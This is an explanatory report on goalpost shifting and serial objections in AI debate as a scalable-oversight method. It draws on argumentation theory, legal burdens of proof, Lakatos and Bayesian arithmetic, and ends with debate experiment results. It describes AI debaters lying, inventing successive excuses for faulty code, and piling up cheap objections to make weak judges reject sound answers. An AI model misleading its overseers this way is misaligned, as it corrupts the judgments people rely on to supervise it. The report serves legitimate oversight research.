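# Goalpost Shifting and Serial Objections in AI Debate

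## How AI debate works and what it means to shift the goalposts

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for the supervisor to check directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and decides which system is right. Researchers class debate under scalable oversight, which aims to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system. They hope that a judge who would not have found a mistake in a long program can still recognise it once a debater points to the line.

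A debater can defeat this arrangement with a tactic familiar from human argument. The debater makes a charge, the opponent answers it, and the debater makes a different charge as though the first had never mattered. If switching carries no penalty, the debater can continue until the turns run out, and the judge can never say that the debater has lost.

### The 2018 game and its premise

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

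AI debate relies on the premise that, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They presented this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others. If it is true, a liar facing a competent opponent will usually lose, and training on the game should push both debaters towards honest answers.

Irving and colleagues' running example is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before it. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won immediately, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. In the 2018 game, debaters who "switch arguments admit defeat and lose". Irving and colleagues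 granted that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they had in mind the end of training, when each debater already leads with its best argument.

A second example of theirs, about counting prime numbers, shows why such strictness is needed. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to 1,048,576, which is 2 to the power 20. The judge cannot count them all but can add, and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice also states how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false too, so Bob names a half with a false count. Alice splits that half again, Bob names a quarter, and after twenty halvings the dispute over a million numbers has narrowed to whether one particular number is prime. The judge tests that number and exposes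 the lie.

Now suppose Alice's total is correct and Bob challenges it anyway. He keeps halving the range until he reaches a single number, Alice is right about it, and he loses. But if the rules let him say that the error must then be in some other part of the range, his loss has settled only one number out of 1,048,576, and he can start again. The whole case for the answer, with every point and counterpoint, is what Irving and colleagues call a tree, and it is far too big to show to the judge. A single path through it is evidence about the rest only because a strong opponent chose that path as the most promising line of attack. If there is no penalty for being refuted, the opponent no longer has any reason to begin with its best objection. The judge then learns from a refutation that one objection was bad, but very little about the answer.

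For the premise to hold, a truthful debater must have good replies, but each exchange must also narrow the dispute towards a claim the judge can check, and the result of that check must count. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language announcement of the proposal, describes the debate as focusing on "simpler and simpler factual disputes" until one is simple enough to judge directly.

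Irving and colleagues gave a formal version of this argument. They showed that with perfect play, and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the question, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They called this an analogy, since real debaters do not play perfectly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) revisits this motivation and argues that learning must be central to the subject. That seems right for goalpost shifting too, because a debater may learn evasion on the way to perfect play, and further training may never eliminate it.

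Several details of the 2018 design make evasion harder. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, the debater attacking the proof must name the first mistake. Naming a lemma as the first mistake concedes that everything before it is correct, so the debater cannot reject one lemma after another. Irving and colleagues also held that a debater need only find a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which reports debates between people, attributes to the 2018 proposal the further rule that the judge should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. Applied literally, these rules would defeat a serial objector at the first refutation, but they would also defeat an honest debater who made one mistake.

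The stopping condition is weaker. A debate is supposed to end when one debater resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, but a debater that loses nothing by speaking again has no reason to resign. Irving and colleagues did describe a symptom of this problem. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of the debate, they wrote, "the model is not working". They proposed checking for this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements.

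They also ran an experiment that bears on how much a liar gains by changing its story. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the players took turns revealing. One player wanted the judge to pick the true digit and the other wanted it to pick a false one. With six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when any false digit would do. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The committed liar could try all nine false digits in separate games, and one success counted as a win, so it gave up only the freedom to change its lie during play. Having that freedom helped the liar considerably. However, the players could not lie about a pixel, and they used a search procedure instead of language, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers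 in a written debate.

### Training or verdict, two answers or one

In the original proposal, debate is a training method. The judge's verdict on each full debate sets the rewards, and the finished system can answer without debating. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe a current example from Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where a single model learns two roles on competition-style mathematics problems. As proposer it writes a solution, and as critic it argues that the solution is wrong. In a longer version, the proposer also gets a rebuttal. A weaker model, which does not change during training, judges each debate eight times. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

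Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that they keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, provided the proposer learns to give correct and aligned answers. On this view, a spurious objection, one that names no real fault, matters because of its effect on the reward. It matters quite a lot if it keeps working, because a critic rewarded for spurious objections will produce more of them.

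Other researchers use debate only to reach a verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did no training and measured how accurately a weak judge labelled proposed answers to coding and logic problems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that outside the laboratory, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. If a spurious objection convinces that person, the immediate harm is that they reject good work. Results from using debate to reach verdicts do not automatically carry over to using it for training, or the reverse. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael observed that experiments had mostly shown supervisors becoming more accurate, whereas the goal is to train more accurate models.

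Debates also differ in how many answers are under discussion. In a two-answer debate, each side defends its own. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater was assigned one of two opposing statements to defend for three rounds, and the prompt forbade conceding or abandoning it. A debater assigned the false statement has to keep finding something new to say. These rules practically require goalpost shifting and serial objections, so a researcher who observes this behaviour learns little about what the model would do if it could give up.

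In a proposer–critic debate, the proposer defends the only answer and the critic has none of its own to protect, which makes it much easier for the critic to switch from one line of attack to another. Elasky and colleagues softened this by letting the critic agree with the proposer, making both debaters keep their positions for the whole round, and allowing both to win. The critic also needs at least two turns to replace an objection after hearing the reply, and in Kenton and colleagues' protocols it speaks only once.

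### A payments program

Suppose a company runs a program that moves money between customer accounts. An AI system, the proposer, has rewritten part of the program and says that transfers under the new code do not change the total across all accounts. The judge is a manager who can follow an explanation of a few lines of code but cannot review the whole program.

The critic says the change has a timing fault. Two transfers might read the same balance at the same moment, and the second would overwrite the first. The proposer points to a lock, which makes the second transfer wait until the first has finished. The judge checks the lock and sees that it does this.

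The critic now says the change has a rounding error. Computers often store decimal fractions inexactly, and the tiny errors could add up over millions of transfers. The proposer shows that the program stores every amount as a whole number of cents and only adds and subtracts, so it never rounds. The judge can check this too.

The critic then says the program may be reading balances from a stale cache, a temporary copy that no longer matches the stored accounts, and the debate reaches its limit.

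It is unclear what the judge should conclude, because the critic has been wrong twice but its third objection to the program sounds serious and nobody has answered it. The objections about the lock, rounding and the cache have no bearing on one another, so after three rounds the judge is as far from a decisive check as at the start. The 2018 rule about naming the first flaw does not help much either, since the possible faults of a payments program, unlike the lines of a proof, don't come in an order.

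The proposer can do the same thing. Suppose the change really is faulty, and the critic produces a test in which the accounts hold 40 dollars less after a batch of transfers than before. The proposer says that the test read the balances while a transfer was half finished. The critic stops all transfers and reads the balances again, and the money is still missing. The proposer says it must be in a holding account for pending payments. The critic checks that account and finds it empty. The proposer then says that a nightly repair job will put the money back. The proposer offers each explanation only after the previous one has failed, and so never has to concede that the original claim is false.

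OpenAI's announcement gives a small example of this from a game in which only the debaters can see a photograph. The honest debater says a spot is a cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed the animal is a dog, cannot concede this and says the spot is a blade of grass. The liar runs out of things to invent sooner than the payments proposer, because a blade of grass would show green above or below the spot and the honest debater can settle the matter by revealing a pixel.

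Philosophers of science call the defender's version an ad hoc hypothesis, an assumption added to save a theory from a failed prediction. In *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, Boudry (2013) does not condemn every such rescue. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier and Adams kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, which astronomers then found and named Neptune. Le Verrier also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but that proposal failed, mainly because nobody could explain why astronomers couldn't see it. Boudry objects to rescues with "no constraints", such as the suggestion by some parapsychologists that sceptical observers suppress psychic powers. People can use that excuse after any failure, and those who do forget about it whenever an experiment succeeds.

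### Drawing the boundaries

*Goalpost shifting* means changing what would settle a dispute after the original test has been met or failed. *Serial objections* are a run of objections in which the critic replaces each refuted one with a new one, without conceding anything or losing standing. The payments critic makes serial objections, and it also shifts the goalposts if it opened by resting its case on the timing fault. A critic can also shift the goalposts with a single objection. For example, it might stay with the timing fault throughout, ask to see a lock, and then, when shown one, ask for a mathematical proof that the lock can never fail. This report treats the defender's run of rescues and the critic's run of objections as two forms of the same failure.

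Serial objection differs from the Gish gallop and the motte-and-bailey. In a Gish gallop, named after the creationist debater Duane Gish, a speaker makes many weak points at once and relies on the opponent not having time to answer them all. A serial objector may raise only one point per turn and let the opponent answer it fully. In a motte-and-bailey, a speaker under attack retreats to a weaker claim that is easy to defend and later returns to the bold one. A serial objector can keep the same bold conclusion throughout and change only the reasons for it.

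The third, and the hardest to handle, is honest discovery of a second fault, where a critic raises a new objection because it has found a new problem, and would have raised it whatever happened to the first objection. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that tested debate by sampling many candidate arguments and selecting the most successful, ran its debaters without hidden reasoning to save money. Its critics therefore thought aloud. A critic would often announce a few flaws, realise one by one that they were not flaws, and then find a real one, by which time the judge had grown very suspicious of it. If the payments program does have a stale cache, the critic that found it third may also have been thinking aloud, and a manager who has learned to punish changes of subject will approve a program that loses money.

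## Burden of proof and when a new objection is legitimate

The manager reviewing the payments program needs to tell a critic who has found another problem from one who has merely lost the last argument, though both may use exactly the same words. Philosophers, logicians and legal theorists who study argument look for the difference in what each side has already claimed or granted, and in which side has to support what. Their tools work quite well against a proposer who keeps rescuing a failed claim, or a critic who demands more after the proposer has met the original standard. They work much less well against a run of unrelated objections, because a critic who only expresses doubt has made almost no claims to be held to.

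### Commitment stores and the price of a retraction

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed keeping a public list of what each speaker has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. Later writers call this list a commitment store. *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) describes Hamblin's demonstration system, in which two players, White and Black, take turns. A statement enters a player's store when that player asserts it or agrees to it, and leaves when the player announces "no commitment". If White asks "Why A?", Black may assert A again, withdraw A, or offer a statement B together with "if B, then A". A player need not believe everything in the store.

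With such a list, the payments critic could not later pretend that it had never alleged a timing fault, but it could delete the entry without penalty. Hamblin's rules let both players retract indefinitely, and Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, looks for a way to stop this without banning retraction. A ban would be worse, he points out, because a discussion can end successfully only when the defender retracts the thesis or the doubter retracts the doubt. His solution, which restates and extends Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), is to allow retraction but attach a small penalty to it.

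Speakers must defend what they assert if someone challenges it, but not what they concede, since a concession only allows the other side to build on it. A speaker can withdraw an assertion without giving a reason, because withdrawing is a way of giving in. If the assertion was the speaker's thesis, the speaker then loses the debate. If it was a reason for the thesis, the speaker also loses any reason that worked only in combination with it and any reason offered in its support.

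In Krabbe's example, Peter claims that the fine skating weather is holding, because John says the almanac predicts it. Olga asks what good the almanac is. Peter admits that it may not be much good and cites weather reports instead. He keeps his thesis but no longer relies on the almanac or on John's testimony. If Olga now asks whether John is trustworthy, she is attacking an argument that Peter no longer makes.

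After comments from Chris Reed, another argumentation researcher, Krabbe restricted this rule to reasons that depend on each other. If a speaker has given several independent reasons, withdrawing one doesn't affect the others. The restriction is sensible, but it also means that commitment stores do little to limit serial objections. The payments critic can withdraw its claims about the timing fault and the rounding error and still press its objection about the stale cache. Whether the critic has lost depends on what the store lists as its thesis. If the thesis is that two transfers can overwrite each other, the critic lost when the judge checked the lock, but if it is that the change is faulty somewhere, refuting a particular fault doesn't refute the thesis. A critic that has only doubted the proposer's claim, and asserted nothing, may have an empty store.

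The manager can also use earlier concessions to judge an objection. Krabbe calls a concession a *presumption* if the speaker must justify retracting it. Suppose the critic agreed at the start that a lock would settle the timing question, and both sides treated this as a presumption. If the critic sees the lock and then demands a mathematical proof, it must justify the change, perhaps by showing that the lock fails when a server restarts. If it can't, it has shifted the goalposts. Krabbe also requires a speaker who accepts an argument's premises, and accepts that they support the conclusion, to accept the conclusion or withdraw one of those concessions. The critic therefore cannot agree that every transfer takes the lock and that the lock prevents overlaps, yet continue to allege overlaps.

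For deadlocks, Walton and Krabbe add a stricter procedure. Either side can demand that the parties settle one point in a sub-dialogue that allows no retractions. If the side that refused to concede the point loses, it must concede, and it can take the concession back only by also withdrawing one of the premises that led to its loss. This makes the result of a narrow dispute hard to undo in an ordinary argument, much as the halving procedure does for a count of primes. The logician Henry Prakken's dialogue system of 2006, which researchers have since run with language models, belongs to the same family.

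### Rules for defending and for closing

The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst wrote ten rules for what they called a critical discussion, in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. Under their burden-of-proof rule, a party who advances a standpoint must defend it on request. *Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments*, an Oregon State University textbook chapter, praises this rule as "clear and simple", but it is harder to say when the burden is active and when a party has discharged it. *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2002) examines both questions. The closing rule gives part of the answer, since it requires a party to withdraw a standpoint it has failed to defend and to withdraw its doubts about a standpoint its opponent has defended conclusively.

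The payments proposer breaks the closing rule. Once the critic had stopped all transfers and found the money still missing, the proposer had to either offer a new defence of its claim or retract it. When the proposer finally says that a nightly job will put the money back, it is defending a different claim, that the total is right by morning. It may defend that claim, but it must first admit that it has given up the original.

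A critic who asks for a lock, sees one and then asks for a proof also breaks the closing rule, along with another of the ten rules, which forbids denying an agreed starting point. A critic who claims there is a stale cache and answers the proposer's request for support with "prove that there isn't" breaks the burden-of-proof rule.

However, a critic who says "I withdraw the rounding objection; now, about the cache" breaks none of these rules. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst drew the code from a longer set of rules, which protects the doubter's right to question any part of the defence throughout the discussion. Those rules forbid making the same move twice, but a serial objector raises a different objection each time. The closing rule helps only if the parties agreed beforehand on what would count as a conclusive defence. People seldom do this for a claim like "Transfers do not change the total",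 because nobody can list in advance every way a program might lose money.

Rules for a critical discussion may also not suit AI debate at all, because they are meant for people who want to resolve a disagreement. Walton's *Commitment, Types of Dialogue & Fallacies* (1992) distinguishes debate from critical discussion because each debater wants to persuade a third party, such as an audience or a referee, and may do so with arguments that are not very rational. An AI critic whose reward depends on the verdict is in the same position, so the closing rule will have an effect only if the judge or the reward enforces it.

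### Who has to show what

Lawyers have had to be precise about burdens of proof, because a court must decide against somebody even when the evidence is unclear. In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor separate three duties that people tend to treat as one.

The *burden of persuasion* determines which party loses an issue if the judge is still in doubt at the end. The law assigns it to one party, and it stays with that party throughout. The *burden of production* is the duty to bring some evidence on an issue before the court must consider that issue. The standard is low, roughly enough evidence for reasonable people to disagree. Once met, this burden plays no further part. The *tactical burden* depends on the state of the argument, not on a rule. A party has it whenever that party would probably lose if the exchange stopped now, so it can pass back and forth any number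 of times.

In a murder trial, the prosecution must prove that the accused killed the victim and meant to, but it does not have to anticipate every possible defence. If the accused pleads self-defence, he must produce some evidence of it, such as a witness who says the victim threatened him with a knife. The prosecution must then persuade the court that it was not self-defence. In contract cases, the party raising an exception has a heavier burden. A defendant who says she was insane when she accepted an offer must both produce evidence and persuade the court, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

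Either arrangement would work for the payments program. In both, the proposer has the burden of persuasion for its basic case, since a manager who is unsure whether new code keeps money safe should not run it. If the debate follows the murder trial, the critic must bring some evidence of a stale cache, and the proposer must then convince the judge that there isn't one. If it follows the contract case, the critic must show that the stale cache is more likely than not. The first arrangement seems better for code that moves money, because a wrong approval does much more harm than a delay. The second might suit a reviewer who handles many harmless changes and loses more by rejecting good ones than by approving bad ones.

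An AI debate without such rules has no burden of production, so the critic can give the proposer a tactical burden just by naming a possibility. Walton similarly distinguishes the global burden of proof, which the parties fix at the start and which decides the whole dispute, from the local burdens that come with individual claims. A serial objector can lose every local exchange while the global question stays open.

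### How "you have not ruled out X" moves the burden

In its weakest form, the critic's third objection is "You have not ruled out a stale cache." This is true of the debate so far, because the proposer has talked only about locks and whole cents. In *The burden of criticism*, Van Laar and Krabbe (2011) call this kind of move a "cautious assertion", a term they borrow from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. The speaker presents a statement as compatible with everything the opponent has shown, without committing to it.

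When the critic says that the proposer has not ruled out a stale cache, the judge is likely to hear that the program may well have one. The critic has offered no support for that, but the tactical burden still passes to the proposer, because a judge left with this thought might vote against the proposer. The proposer now has to find every place where the program reads a balance and show that each one uses the stored account, which takes far more words than the objection did. If the proposer succeeds, the critic has nothing to retract, because it never claimed that the cache was stale. It can then object that the proposer has not ruled out a fault in currency conversion either.

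Walton gives a cruder example of shifting the burden of proof. Alfred says that Bob stole Kathy's rake, and cites Mary, who saw Bob take it from the yard. Dana replies that Mary has lied in the past. Instead of defending his witness, Alfred asks Dana to prove that Bob did not steal the rake. Dana answers that Bob has a bill of sale. If Bob had lost it, Alfred's accusation would have looked stronger, although Alfred had offered no new support for it.

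Argumentation theorists disagree about whether someone who raises a possibility must support it with evidence. They study this mostly through standard patterns of argument, such as the appeal to an expert, each of which has a list of critical questions that a listener can ask. On the usual account, as Godden and Walton (2007) describe it, merely asking one of these questions defeats the presumption in favour of the argument. On a rival account, the asker must back the question with some evidence before anyone has to answer it. In *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, Walton and Godden list the link between critical questions and the burden of proof among the field's unsolved problems.

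*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) assigns the burden of proof according to the kind of question a listener raises. If the question concerns something the argument needs in order to work, the listener only has to ask it. If it suggests an exceptional circumstance in which the argument would fail, the listener must bring evidence. For example, when a speaker relies on an expert, a listener can simply ask whether the expert works in the relevant field, but needs some ground for suggesting that the expert has taken a bribe.

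This seems the right way to treat the payments critic. Suppose the proposer argues that transfers cannot overlap because every transfer takes the lock. The critic may ask, without any evidence, whether refunds take the lock too, because the proposer's argument requires that they do. But if the critic objects that a cache may be stale, it should point to something about this program, such as a line that reads a balance from temporary memory, since almost any program could have a stale cache. The critic does not have to prove that the fault is real, but it does need a reason, specific to this program, to think that it may be.

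Van Laar and Krabbe are more lenient. In their view, a critic who only doubts a claim it never granted may refuse to explain why, and the defender cannot demand a proof of the opposite. Only a critic who goes back on a presumption must explain itself when asked, and they call refusing to do so the fallacy of thwarting. But they think the discussion goes better if a critic gives its grounds even when it doesn't have to, because the defender then knows what would settle the doubt. If the critic doubts the payments program because of a possible stale cache, the defender can show either that there is no stale cache or that one would do no harm. A critic who has accepted that either answer would settle the doubt will find it harder to demand something else later.

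In his conference commentary on van Laar and Krabbe's paper, the philosopher Marcelo Dascal objected that critics cannot have a duty to volunteer their grounds in every kind of debate, because helping an opponent to answer is self-defeating when the speaker's goal is to win. Debaters in the 2018 debate game have that goal, so its designers could not expect critics to volunteer their grounds and would have to require them to state them.

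A better objection to requiring evidence is that the critic may have no way to get it. Gordon and colleagues mention that the law of civil procedure sometimes places the burden of proof on the party with better access to the evidence. A critic that cannot run the payments program or inspect its settings may have a reasonable suspicion that it cannot support. In that case it would be fairer to make the proposer answer, or to give the critic access.

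### Lakatos's test for a new mechanism

When the payments proposer explains the missing 40 dollars with a holding account, it adds a mechanism to save its claim. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos gave a test for such additions in his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He allowed scientists to add hypotheses to protect a theory from conflicting results, provided the amended theory predicts things the old version did not and some of these predictions turn out to be true. Lakatos called a line of research that meets both conditions progressive, and one that is only patched after each failure degenerating.

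The first condition is easy to apply to a single rescue. If the proposer says the money is in the holding account, the critic can check whether that account contains 40 dollars. If the proposer had instead said that the test must have gone wrong somehow, the critic would have nothing to check, and the judge could set the explanation aside.

But each of the payments proposer's explanations meets the first condition. It implies something the critic can check, so on its own it isn't an empty excuse. Lakatos illustrated this pattern with an imaginary astronomer who defends Newton's theory as Le Verrier did, by suggesting that an unseen planet has pulled a known one off course. A new telescope finds nothing. The astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, and asks for a satellite to detect the cloud. The satellite finds nothing either, so the astronomer suggests that a magnetic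 field disturbed its instruments. Every hypothesis is testable and every test fails, but the astronomer never gives up Newton's theory. The problem appears only when we apply the second condition to the whole series and ask how many of the predictions came true.

Lakatos declined to say how many failures are too many. He thought a scientist could reasonably stay with a degenerating line of research, since it might recover, as long as the scientist did not hide its poor record. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit forbids nothing, because a scientist can always wait a little longer. In AI debate, the number of turns is limited, and the judge must reach a decision once they run out. A proposer whose three explanations have all failed inspection by then has a very weak case.

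The same test is of some use against critics. If a program really has a stale cache, it should sometimes return the old figure when it reads a balance immediately after a transfer. An objection about a fault that appears only under conditions nobody can reproduce has no such testable consequence, so the judge can discount it. However, this is all the test can do against critics. A series of rescues counts against the proposer because every rescue protects the same claim. The critic's objections don't have to be connected in that way, since a badly written program can easily have unrelated timing and cache faults.

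### One real fault is enough

Serial objection is also logically defensible, because a single real fault makes the proposer's claim false, whatever happened to the earlier objections. Karl Popper based his account of science on the same asymmetry. One failed prediction can refute a general theory, but no number of successful predictions can prove it.

Prakken and Sartor's logic gives the same result. It tests an argument through an imagined game in which an opponent brings every counterargument it can construct. The argument stands only if the defender can beat each counterargument and each later reply, so a single surviving counterargument defeats it. For most issues the opponent also has the easier task, because it only needs to leave a doubt, while the defender has to remove it. A critic that loses three exchanges and wins the fourth has therefore legitimately won the game.

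In this game, though, the players draw all their arguments from a fixed stock of information, so the opponent can run out of moves, and the defender then wins. In a live dispute either side can add information, and Prakken and Sartor show that an argument's standing can then change. A critic that may keep adding possible faults never runs out of moves. The serial objector is right that three refutations do not rule out a fourth fault, but even hundreds of refutations would not rule out a further one. Because this is true of sound and faulty programs alike, it is not a reason to reject this program in particular, and a manager who treated it as one would never approve any program.

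A judge should still consider a new objection from a critic who has failed several times, even if, as many people would say, that critic has lost the right to be presumed serious. The objection might come with a test showing that part of an earlier burden of proof is still unmet, and such a test is worth just as much whoever proposes it.

The answer is partly right as a point about credibility. In Prakken and Sartor's murder case, a prosecution witness says that the accused had time to run away, and the defence shows that the witness was a friend of the victim. This removes the only reason for believing the statement, which was that the witness said so, but it does not make the statement false. A run of failed objections similarly weakens "there is a cache problem in this program, believe me", but it has no bearing on a line of code that the judge can read.

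The reason for the failures matters too. If the critic leads with its best objection, as the 2018 game assumes, a failure gives the judge some probabilistic evidence about the objections still to come. If the critic is thinking aloud, as Arcadia Alignment's critics did, an early failure is much weaker evidence. The kind of mistake also matters, because a critic that alleges rounding errors in a program that plainly stores whole cents has probably not looked at the program, while one that misjudges a subtle lock may have.

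It seems reasonable, then, to require a critic with a bad record to support new objections with evidence. After two failures, the manager could decline to discuss "have you considered the cache?" but still examine a test or a line of code. In legal terms, the critic's burden of production increases while the burden of persuasion stays with the proposer. This rule disadvantages critics who sense a real fault that they cannot yet document, and they may learn to keep quiet about it until it is too late.

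Dutch civil procedure is harsher. The court cannot accept an exception unless the defendant claims it at the first possible stage. The same rule would end serial objections in AI debate. But a defendant who forgets an exception mostly harms herself, whereas if the payments critic noticed the stale cache one turn too late, the rule would bar the objection and customers would lose money.

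## Why a run of weak objections can beat a sound answer

A rule as harsh as the Dutch one would be hard to justify if spurious objections seldom changed a verdict. Simple arithmetic suggests they could change many, because raising a doubt usually takes far fewer words than removing it.

### The cost of a reply

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a critic and a proposer each have 150 words and the proposer's answer is correct. Each objection takes the critic 15 words, enough to say "Transfers may read a stale balance from the cache, so the total could slowly drift." Each rebuttal takes 50 words, because the proposer has to point to the relevant code and explain why it is safe. The critic can therefore raise ten objections, but the proposer can answer only three, leaving seven unanswered.

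Suppose that answered objections have no effect, that each of the seven unanswered objections has an independent 10% chance of convincing the judge, and that the judge rejects the answer if even one convinces. The sound answer survives only if all seven fail, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power 7, or about 48%, so it loses about 52% of the time.

If the word limits cover the whole debate, it makes no difference whether the critic raises all ten objections at once or one per turn. When they come one per turn, the proposer answers the first three fully and then has no words left for the other seven.

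Equal word limits favour whichever side needs fewer words per move, even though they look fair. If each side has W words, an objection takes c words and a rebuttal takes r, then W/c − W/r objections go unanswered. That number grows with W, so a longer debate makes the problem worse. With 300 words each, fourteen objections go unanswered and the sound answer loses 77% of the time. To answer all ten objections in the original example, the proposer would need 500 words, while the critic needs only 150 to raise them.

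The extra objections don't help the judge much when the answer is faulty. Suppose one of the ten objections is real and has an 80% chance of convincing the judge whatever the proposer says. If the critic raises only that one, the judge rejects the faulty answer 80% of the time. If the critic adds nine weak objections and the proposer answers three of those, the figure rises to 89%. The weak objections therefore catch another 9% of the faulty answers, but they also make the judge reject about half of the sound ones. A critic rewarded for rejections gains in both cases, so it has an incentive to add them.

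The 52% figure depends heavily on the objections persuading judges independently of one another. If the same tenth of judges accept every unanswered objection and the rest accept none, the sound answer loses only 10% of the time, however many there are. If each objection persuades a different tenth of judges, it loses 70% of the time. The model also treats every objection as equally persuasive. A proposer who knows which objections worry the judge can answer those and leave the weakest unanswered, which would lower the 52%.

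People may not add up arguments this way. *The paradox of argument strength* distinguishes two patterns in research on how people form impressions of others and evaluate bundles of products. Some people add, so every extra argument helps, while others average, so a weak argument weakens a strong one. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes averaging in judgments about evidence, where adding weak support to very strong support can lower belief in the conclusion. To a judge who averages, ten equally weak objections are no more convincing than one. But such a judge would also underrate an honest critic who found one real fault and mentioned nine passing doubts.

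The least realistic assumption, at least for a careful judge, is that the tenth objection is as likely to succeed as the first. By then the judge has seen three objections refuted and should have learned from them.

### What a refuted objection is worth

Even if the proposer has enough words to answer every objection and the judge can inspect each one, the judge will sometimes make mistakes. Against a correct answer, an objection fails inspection 95% of the time, and the judge mistakes it for a real one the other 5%. Against a wrong answer, an objection fails 60% of the time, since many of the critic's guesses will miss the actual fault. These numbers are illustrative too.

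An objection is then 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, times as likely to fail if the answer is correct as if it is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the judge multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 1.58 after each failure. Four failures turn even odds into about 6.3 to 1, an 86% chance that the answer is correct.

A judge who starts afresh after each objection discards this evidence and can often reject correct answers as a result. Suppose the judge makes a mistake once in twenty inspections and rejects an answer as soon as one objection passes. If the critic raises ten objections against a correct answer, the judge will reject it 40% of the time, even if the answer's defender has unlimited room to reply.

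Suppose an objection has a 40% chance of passing if the answer is wrong and a 5% chance if it is correct. Nine objections fail and the tenth passes. A judge who began at even odds and remembers only the tenth would put the chance that the answer is correct at 11%, while a judge who counted all ten would put it at 89%.

One real fault is still enough to make an answer wrong, but this judge knows only that the alleged fault passed an inspection that sometimes goes wrong. If the tenth objection comes with better evidence, such as a test that a correct program would fail only once in a thousand times, the chance that the answer is correct drops to about 14%, even after nine failed objections.

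An objection that nobody has checked should change the judge's confidence only if critics raise such objections more often against wrong answers than against correct ones. A critic that always objects raises them equally often against both. With the numbers above, the payments critic's two failures leave the manager 71% confident that the code is correct, and its mention of a stale cache doesn't change that. Because 71% is too low to run code that moves money, she should have someone check the cache.

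All this assumes that every failure carries the same weight. Suppose instead that the critic leads with its best objection, as in the 2018 game, and that against a wrong answer this objection fails only 30% of the time, while later ones fail 90% of the time. For a critic that thinks aloud, like Arcadia Alignment's, suppose that each of the first four objections fails 90% of the time against a wrong answer. In both cases, any objection still fails 95% of the time against a correct answer. The table starts from even odds and gives the chance that the answer is correct after each failure.

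| Objections refuted | Equally good objections | Best objection first | Thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 76% | 51% |
| 2 | 71% | 77% | 53% |
| 3 | 80% | 78% | 54% |
| 4 | 86% | 79% | 55% |

If a critic is raising objections as they come to mind, refuting four of them is weaker evidence that the answer is sound than refuting one objection that was the critic's best. A judge who doesn't know whether the critic is thinking aloud or presenting its best objection therefore can't rely on the number of refutations.

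Failures can also share a cause. Four objections that rest on the same misreading of the program amount to one failure, and four failed objections about timing are little evidence about whether it rounds correctly. If the critic cannot recognise the fault, its objections will fail as often against wrong answers as against correct ones, and the judge should learn nothing from them. How much the judge can learn depends on how much better the critic's objections do against wrong answers, and researchers can measure something close to that.

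### When a critic's objections inform a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 competitive-programming problems and on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A proposer wrote an answer. A critic running on the same model declared whether it agreed, both made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

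They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. They also had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record how often the judge had done its own checking.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
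|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
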